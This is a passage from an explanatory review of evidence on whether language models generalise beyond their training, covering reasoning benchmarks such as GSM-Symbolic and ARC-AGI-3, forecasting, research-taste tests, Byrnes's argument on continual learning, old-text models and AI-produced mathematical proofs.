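On harder problems, from competition mathematics, reward training alone was less effective than fine-tuning. A model four times as large scored higher but did not improve more from reward training. Training the model on another 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning before reward training increased that improvement substantially, and reward training then matched fine-tuning. The more often a copy of the model succeeded before reward training, the better it did afterwards. These results are what we would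 expect under the objection if text matters because it supplies the first successes.

Bansal and colleagues also give Han and colleagues some support. Reward training raised pass@1 both on the early copies and after fine-tuning, but it raised pass@32 only on the early copies and slightly lowered it after fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning restricts exploration. But fine-tuning had already raised pass@32 a lot, and the two routes ended at about the same level, so the later reward training may have had less left to add.

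### How much of the objection remains

For games like Go, AlphaZero fully answers the objection, and does so at full scale. For language, the best answers replace human text with another source of worked examples. Lake and Baroni's grammars do this for one narrow skill, whereas *Absolute Zero* started from text-trained models. *ZeroHero* (2026) trains agents with up to 50 million weights from scratch, but they first imitate successful attempts by a larger language model. They therefore still depend indirectly on the text that model was trained on.

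The evidence that a model can do without human text in the first stage of training is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can do without imitation. A direct test of the original proposal would train a blank model with rewards on artificial tasks, move its middle layers into a language model, and compare the result with a model trained on text using the same amount of computing power. Han and colleagues report no such experiment. Even if it succeeded, the model would still need to learn a language and many facts, and Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that training on a few billion tokens of well-chosen text is an efficient way to start.

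## How well does current models' reasoning hold up on unfamiliar tasks?

Many of the experiments so far used small models whose training data the researchers controlled. Researchers can't do this with the leading models, whose developers don't publish the data. Instead, they change one aspect of a kind of problem that the models handle well and check whether accuracy falls, or they invent tasks that nobody could have prepared for.

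### New names, numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. This gave them 50 versions of the same test, all needing the same reasoning steps as the original. They tested 25 models, most of them small open ones.

The best and worst scores across versions were more than 12 points apart for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning, but chance could produce a spread of this size. If a model has an independent 85% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 16 points apart. A model that reasons but occasionally slips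 would therefore also show some spread, though a perfect reasoner would show none.

A better sign of trouble is that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on a typical new version, perhaps because some of the originals had leaked into their training data. These 21 results aren't independent, though, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to contain slightly easier numbers, all the models would benefit. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers did.

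The researchers also made the questions longer. In the original version of one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and the hardest also takes 25% off bills over $10, which brings the hour to $18. Accuracy fell by more with each added clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues see this as further evidence that the models aren't really reasoning, because the number of steps grows only steadily. A constant error rate per step would make each drop slightly smaller than the last. But a conditional discount is probably harder than another price band, so the drops may have grown because the later clauses were more difficult.

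The most convincing test in GSM-Symbolic added an irrelevant detail to school maths problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by over 65% for the worst affected, and most models did no better after seeing eight worked solutions to the same question without the irrelevant detail. School problems rarely include such details, so the models had apparently learned to use every number. This is a failure of contextual generalisation, at least in models from 2024.

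### Longer problems

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from the same group at Apple, tested extrapolation with four puzzles that can be made as large as needed. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write out every move, and a simulator checked each one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models also began to write shorter traces, although they were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that these models have not learned to solve problems in a general way.

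The best-known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves therefore roughly doubles with each disk, and comes to 2ⁿ − 1. Suppose that a move takes ten tokens to write and that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time:

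| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

On these assumptions, a 13-disk solution doesn't fit within the limit, so a model would fail however well it reasoned. The last column shows that accuracy would collapse with even fewer disks. A model that is equally reliable at every move goes from mostly right at eight disks to almost always wrong at twelve, with no change in its reasoning. This may also be why giving the models the algorithm didn't help when Shojaee and colleagues tried it, since a model given the method can still make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

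*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes a similar objection. It reports that several models of the time, when asked for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. It also argues that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows mechanically from the last, whereas finding the shortest plan for rearranging blocks is hard even when the plan is short. The test was preliminary, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have written it from memory.

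The token limit doesn't explain every failure. In Checker Jumping, two rows of n checkers swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 120 for ten checkers of each colour, yet the models' accuracy collapsed on this puzzle too. River Crossing has a different flaw, because it has no solution for six or more pairs of people when the boat holds three. Failures at those sizes shouldn't count against a model. The remaining results are good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures without tools. Newer models can often avoid such procedures by writing a program, as GPT-6 Astra did in some of the games described below.

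*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao and colleagues' study of letter strings, makes the broader claim that written reasoning works only on problems close to the training data. But if a small model is trained on two operations in only one order, nothing in its training shows that the order can vary. Its wrong steps on the opposite order are therefore weak evidence about models trained on millions of procedures. Small models can also do better when their training is more varied, as Lake and Baroni's network did on new grammars. The study is convincing about the effects of narrow training, but it can't show how narrow a large model's training is.

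### Tasks with unknown rules

Transfer between fields is hard to test in leading models because developers train them in almost every field that has checkable answers. Controlled experiments have found gains, such as better science scores after training on mathematics, but the gains come partly from better answer formatting. One way to test models despite their broad training is to invent tasks that belong to no field, as the ARC Prize Foundation does.

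ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019, is a set of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each task shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per task. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and scores passed 50% only in 2024, with systems that trained further on each task's own examples. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but each task combines several interacting rules and takes people about five minutes. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%.

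ARC-AGI-3, the game benchmark of March 2026, gives no examples, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. If people need h actions to complete a level and the system needs a, its score for the level is

(h/a)²

with a small bonus for beating people. Twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and ten times as many would earn 1%. Later levels, which combine what earlier ones taught, carry more weight. To keep the games different from one another, the foundation checked whether one program could solve two of them while being less than half as long as two separate programs, and treated such pairs as too similar.

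The claim that people can solve every game is based on tests in which ten members of the public tried each one. The foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed a level, so it excludes people who gave up.

The leading models of March 2026 scored 0.5% or less. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these later scores, in per cent:

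| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |

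The benchmark thus went from almost entirely unsolved to solved in eight months. Part of the jump comes from the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and up to 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. The second condition seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their thoughts after every move. It also isn't tailored to these games, unlike the harnesses ARC Prize tested in March. One of those raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

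With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected an efficiency gap to remain even after machines could finish the games. Astra kept track of the games in its own shorthand, and when it could run code, it wrote a separate solver for each kind of obstacle in one maze.

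People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set. Human testers earned $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished, which comes to less than $18 a game. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it is based only on the number of actions.

These results contradict the claim that language models can't discover unfamiliar rules. They are weaker evidence about discovery in general, because the games are deterministic and a level clearly ends when the player wins. Astra still failed more than half the time on the faulty production systems in *ACED*. ARC Prize itself doesn't consider Astra's result proof of general intelligence.

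### Questions without an exact check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) give a plausible reason to expect one in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. Training rewards can only approximate what people want on open-ended tasks, because these may have several good answers, whose quality depends on context or long-term consequences.

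Forecasting takes judgement, but events eventually provide an exact check. In 2025, Metaculus, which runs forecasting contests, was still publishing headlines such as "Pros Maintain Clear Lead". *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question between May and August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. In the spring, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

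The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. But forecasters see a market price for some ForecastBench questions, and *The copier line* (2026) finds that none of 527 forecasters demonstrably beat that price, while 442 did worse. So a model may be able to match superforecasters on those questions by doing little more than copying the market price.

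*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, a kind of judgement closer to research. The benchmark has eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting pre-training data. The model reads the problem and describes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. The model can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem was the baseline.

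The main measure is how much computing time a model needs to match an expert's result. A model that takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The baseline is the best result among the people who tried each problem, about three on average, not the best of all 24. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert, most of it salary.

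Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The models seem to be improving more in how quickly they reach good solutions than in how good those solutions are. They also had weaknesses in interpreting results. In the best human attempts, people first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then disregarded any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

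None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Most adjusted known recipes or combined known parts. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so this result is not clear evidence of a limit on what models can do. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for an invention to help.

Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method and the validation data on four of the problems, to test how models perform when they can't check their work. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither fall is statistically significant, and the experts, who had the scores available, might also have been slower without them. Still, a loss of about half is what Kapoor and colleagues would predict. But the newer model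 didn't lose a larger share of its efficiency than the older one, so this comparison doesn't suggest that the gap is growing.

In all of these problems, someone else had chosen the question, and models do worse when they have to judge which questions are worth asking. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test that gives a model 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asks it to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers agree about 77% of the time. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions. R&D World describes a similar problem in agents that worked as independent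 researchers for six days. They could review the literature, write code and run experiments, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers scored their papers low enough for rejection.

There is a gap, and it seems widest in choosing problems, but the evidence that it is growing is weaker. Each test of choosing questions covers only one point in time and scores models against the preferences of particular people, who may be wrong about which research will turn out well. In forecasting, AI has almost caught up with people. AI could still be improving faster in verifiable fields than in judgement, since AI systems now prove open conjectures in mathematics.

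### When the training data are unknown

All these tests are supposed to present something new, but outsiders can't confirm that when a model's training data are secret. The simplest problem is contamination, where test questions leak into the training data. If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of a test and can solve 60% of the rest, it will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. It would score 60% on a freshly written version, but harder questions could cause the same drop, and that is difficult to rule out.

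Shojaee and colleagues found that solutions to older AIME problems may have leaked into models' training data. People did better on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. This is weak evidence, since there are only 30 problems a year. Direct checks for memorisation can also fail. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* (2026) pointed out that the paper's check had classed a December 2025 study as memorised by a model released two months earlier.

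Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark even if its questions stay secret. They can have a model invent thousands or millions of similar tasks, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning traces until any new task closely resembles one the model has trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is a trace in which Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC tasks use, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. This shows that the model had learned ARC's format, but not that it had seen the answers.

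The foundation made ARC-AGI-3's hidden games different from the 25 public ones and said that its official ranking would discount gains from systems prepared specially for the test. However, it can't inspect what a general model has practised. By the time ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players had completed or attempted more than a million games, and developers can generate others. GPT-6's score could therefore come from a general ability to discover rules or from extensive practice on small invented games. If it came from practice, the result would still have value, because the model had to work out the rules of each hidden game. But in Chollet's terms, it would show broad generalisation within a domain the developers had prepared for, not extreme generalisation.

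Forecasting scores are less likely to be inflated by training data, since nobody can train on events that haven't happened. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Astra scored 62.7% or 98.6% on the same games, at the same reasoning setting, depending on what the harness let it remember, so a failure may be caused by the test set-up rather than the model. Zhang and colleagues built their training data from scratch, which removes the uncertainty about what the model has seen, but their model was very small.

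## Can a system trained on human work form concepts that the work lacks?

The tasks discussed so far were often new to the models, but a person could explain nearly all of them using familiar ideas. Some problems need ideas that nobody has had yet. The Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* gives the example of subtracting three from two, which a calculator couldn't do before people had the concept of negative numbers. Mathematicians call creating such concepts theory building.

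A new concept is different from a new construction, which is a new object that existing concepts can fully define, such as an unusual arrangement of points on a plane. Linear algebra is a body of concepts, because its vectors, matrices and eigenvectors depend on one another and let people ask questions they couldn't ask before. The boundary isn't sharp, since matrices began as a shorthand for systems of equations. A model can also surpass people using only concepts they already have. For example, it can outplay every chess player it copied, and predicting text can demand more than the text's writers could do.

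### Byrnes's argument

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a system can't learn continual learning by imitation. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. Most language models lack this ability because they start each conversation with the same weights and no memory of the last one. Byrnes means the kind of learning a scientist does over years, building new ideas on other recent ones, and not just remembering facts.

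His main example is a deep Q-network, a program that learns to play a video game by changing its weights after its own successes and failures. The argument goes as follows:

1. The program starts out playing at random and improves over a million steps. Each change to its weights builds on earlier ones, much as a person's brain changes during months of study.
2. A language model, or any similar imitator, trains on a record of all this and learns to predict the program's moves at every stage.
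3. Developers then freeze the imitator's weights and let it play on from where the record stops.
4. To keep improving as the program would have, the imitator must work out what millions of further weight changes would lead to, using only its activations, the temporary numbers inside the network as it processes text.
5. The only practical way to find out what those changes lead to is to make them. A system that makes them is running the learning algorithm itself and no longer imitating it.

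Byrnes concludes that the imitator won't discover strategies far better than any it saw, even if every move of the game fits in its prompt. He thinks the same limit applies to models that imitate how people learn, including models also trained with rewards. He expects that a group of brilliant people sealed in a building for a century would develop new sciences, but that a group of language models with frozen weights would not, however much they could write down.

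He also leaves several things open:

- He accepts that an imaginary computer with unlimited power could imitate a learner perfectly, so his claim is about what is practical.
- He accepts that future models might match what brilliant people do in one minute, because a network can imitate a few weight changes in its activations.
- His essay takes no position on whether today's leading models get most of their ability from imitation, though he said in the discussion that he thinks so.
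- It also takes no position on whether developers could build a continual learner by adding a program that keeps updating a language model's weights.

The fourth step is the weakest. An imitator could keep improving without reproducing the program's weights. People and Q-networks, for example, learn the same game by very different methods. The argument therefore also needs the claim that no method can learn very much without a long series of lasting changes inside the learner.

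### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes defends that claim with a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's prompt and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, while a person with the same books could succeed after some weeks or months.

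His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't understand matrices. A person can learn about matrices first, which changes their brain, and then return to the sentence. A language model processes text through a fixed series of layers, and within one pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If understanding each new concept takes five layers, a model with 100 layers can build a chain of at most 20 new concepts in a pass, however long the textbook is. Five is a made-up figure. Nobody knows the real number, and it may differ greatly between concepts.

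Nobody has run this experiment. As indirect evidence, Byrnes points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pre-training data, and that models do worse on large private programs unlike anything on the internet. Both facts fit his view, but they also fit the milder view that models can learn new concepts from a prompt, though inefficiently.

### Replies that attack the premise

Commenters on the essay replied that a model can get around the limit on layers by writing. Each token it writes re-enters at the first layer, so a conclusion that took 100 layers to reach becomes available to the early layers of the next pass. A note of 1,000 tokens could involve up to 100,000 layers in series. However, each step has to pass through a single token, which carries at most 15 bits if the vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, whereas a model's internal state at one position may consist of thousands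 of numbers.

Byrnes answers that if a model can't make sense of eigenvectors in a single pass through a good textbook, it won't do so in a single pass through its own notes, because its weights haven't changed. He admits that a model could follow written rules for multiplying matrices without understanding them, as a person can carry out a computer program by hand. The disagreement is therefore about whether any text could explain eigenvectors so well that a model could immediately use the idea fluently.

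Reward training might teach models to write such text. Developers could have a model attempt one task, write notes, and attempt a related task with those notes, then reward it for success on both. The model might learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers, to try several of them, and to notice when one isn't working. The commenter who proposed this accepted that current models are bad at writing such explanations and that reward training is an inefficient way to teach the skill.

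On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did far worse when it had only its notes than when it also had its earlier reasoning, so the notes left out much of what it had worked out. With both, it learned unfamiliar games while its weights were frozen. But the rules of these games are much simpler than linear algebra, so this doesn't settle the question.

Other critics say that networks have already learned how to learn. One critic trained a small recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, to imitate a standard method for choosing between slot machines. The training covered 50 choices, but the network was still learning correctly at the hundredth. This counts against the claim in its most general form, but the network only had to keep something like a running average for each machine. Lake and Baroni's network, which worked out new artificial grammars while its weights were frozen,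 is a richer example, though every grammar was of a kind it had practised on.

Byrnes thinks published claims of this sort confuse learning a teacher's strategies with learning how to learn. If someone watches a friend take an hour to beat a game and then wins in five minutes, they may only have copied the winning strategy. As a better test, he suggests ending the recordings well before the teacher stops improving and checking whether the imitator goes on to do better than anything in them. Positive results in a few complicated games would seriously weaken his argument.

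### Replies that accept it and change the system

Some critics accept the limit but attribute it to the network's design. They suggest letting the first layer read the last layer's output from the previous token, or giving the model an internal state as large as its weights. Byrnes agrees that such a state could in principle substitute for changing the weights, but doubts that training would ever produce a model that uses it that way.

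A more direct solution is to change the weights. In February 2026 the company Sakana presented a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of weight changes for a language model, without the usual slow fine-tuning. Developers could also let a model work for a few months, select its best results and include them in the next round of training. Patel's proposal that models learn from their use is of this kind. Byrnes's main point still holds for all of these methods, because the lasting learning comes from a program that updates weights. But the point matters less in practice if updates are frequent, because the limit applies only between them.

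Updating a network's weights to teach it something new can make it lose older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Records of ordinary work are also hard to turn into useful training examples. In tests that presented new fields and changing facts one after another, distillation built up knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning was best at replacing them but was sensitive to errors in the rewards. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic has some evidence that continual learning is not as difficult as it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

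Byrnes doubts that language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights without human help, but he presents this as a separate belief that his argument doesn't establish.

### Models trained only on old text

Training a model on text from before a particular date is the closest anyone has come to the linear algebra experiment. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and the same amount of computing power.

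Programming a digital computer was unknown in 1930, so researchers tested whether models trained only on text from that time or earlier could learn Python from examples. They compared these old-text models with modern ones in pairs of several sizes, using problems from HumanEval, the set on which OpenAI tested Codex. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions, and each model had 100 attempts per problem. The old-text models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though their results improved slowly with size. Every correct program from the old-text models was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

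In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is reasonable, but people in 1930 knew about ciphers and subtraction, so only the notation was new to the model.

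The failures aren't strong evidence for Byrnes's claim either. Talkie is small by the standards of 2026, and the test gave it a few examples but no explanation of the language. A clever person from 1930 might not have done much better. Talkie's training text was also poor because all of it came from scanned pages. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions by people, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie's modern twin was trained on text that included code. A fairer test of Byrnes's claim would give a much larger model trained on old text a full Python textbook and plenty of room to take notes.

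Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Old books can have modern introductions, and some modern documents carry the wrong date. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, despite a filter meant to remove such material. Similar leaks about computing would make its few correct programs less impressive.

*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* applies the idea to physics. This model has 3.3 billion weights and was first trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. Its developers then trained it further on physics texts, fine-tuned it on physics examples, and used reinforcement learning to reward its reasoning about why nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain certain observations. These include the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the radiation from hot objects. The model scored 0.58 on the developers'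 own test, and a later version did better.

The score is hard to interpret because the model card gives no scale for it and no result for a comparable model. The developers also report the score from the point in training where it peaked, so part of it may be luck. More importantly, the questions contain a large hint, because they already pick out the observations that called for new theories. Physicists in 1900 had many puzzling observations, and part of their achievement was to recognise which ones those were. Explaining why an old theory fails is also much easier than inventing quantum mechanics to replace it.

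Modern knowledge can also get in through the rewards. Whoever or whatever scores the explanations has to recognise a good one, and probably uses modern physics to do so. Levine and colleagues saw something similar when they used a present-day Claude model to judge Talkie's conversations. After this training, an early version of Talkie began to answer in listicles.

Levine and colleagues also mention a harder test. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Even this would partly test the ability to combine existing ideas, because the curved geometry Einstein needed was already decades old.

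### New constructions in mathematics

The leading models of 2026 are much more capable than Talkie, and they have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Their training included nearly all published mathematics, so the question here is whether they went beyond it.

One early success came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five points, for example, can have at most seven such pairs. Erdős conjectured that, for n points, the maximum grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every fixed ε above zero. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ), for some fixed δ above zero. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) calls this the first time an AI had independently solved a prominent open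 problem central to a field of mathematics.

According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), the model combined existing ideas from several fields and introduced no genuinely new techniques. The result is therefore a new construction made with known concepts. Byrnes accepts that models can combine what they know in new ways, so this result is consistent with his argument. Such combinations can still be far from obvious, since mathematicians had missed this one for 80 years.

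The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is an even clearer case. The conjecture was that a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions, is the same nonzero number everywhere. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse is (x, y) → (x − y², y). By July 2026 someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a map in three dimensions that meets the condition but has no polynomial inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that this map is very quick to check but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Finding it took some insight, but stating it requires only concepts that the conjecture already used.

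In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding solutions even slightly better than those from a standard method is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She said the proof introduces a completely new construction, a code unlike those used in earlier work.

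A code in this sense is a redundant way of writing down a value, so that a few random checks can reveal errors. The best-known one in this field, the long code, lists the answers to every possible yes-or-no question about the value. A value with three possibilities has eight such questions, so its long code takes eight bits. Mathematicians have studied codes since the 1940s, so a new code falls within a known concept. But the new code goes further than the unit distance result, because the model had to invent an object that wasn't in its training data and then reason about it at length.

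This counts against the strongest version of Byrnes's view, in which a model can use a concept well only if the concept is already in its weights. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model mostly worked from a single prompt and used about three hours of computing per solution, so its weights probably stayed fixed. The evidence doesn't refute his prediction about linear algebra, because one new code is much less than a whole set of interdependent concepts. Moshkovitz was also giving a first impression and found much of the proof unclear. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that people had understood almost none of the new proofs.

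### Did the Riemann proof need new concepts?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for a new body of concepts. According to the hypothesis, all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would tell mathematicians much about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in March 2026 Tao said a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected fields. Only a new type of mathematics would be a new body of concepts.

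An earlier result drew on familiar ideas. In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that the zeros all lie within a fixed distance of the line, smaller than mathematicians could previously guarantee. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that by November AI had proved this distance is at most 3/8. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the quasi-Riemann proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but never managed to put together.

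On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the full hypothesis. The proof, which he had produced with Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and independent groups confirmed it within a day. Keating's first impression was that it uses "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it too early to say how much of it was new theory and how much came from existing techniques. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood, and that Claude then supplied key steps.

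The proof soon became much shorter. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports versions with 300,000 and 76,000 lines, and says that leading mathematicians are starting to understand it. Most of the original code was therefore unnecessary, so its length isn't evidence of new concepts. Long chains of new definitions, each depending on earlier ones, would be better evidence. Researchers could look for these chains because Lean code records the dependencies, but they would have to separate real ideas from bookkeeping. If the shortest versions still contain long chains of new ideas, and Claude's weights stayed frozen while it worked, the proof would be strong evidence against Byrnes's prediction. If the chains are short, Claude may have found a new connection between existing fields, which Tao had named as the other way to reach a proof.

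One of Byrnes's objections would still hold even if this proof contained a deep new theory. He points out that AI systems have relied on Lean to check their proofs, whereas people developed mathematics for thousands of years without it. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition, but not that the definition is worth having. Training on checked proofs rewards a useful concept only when it helps to finish a proof soon afterwards, but negative numbers and matrices proved useful over centuries, in problems that their inventors never considered.
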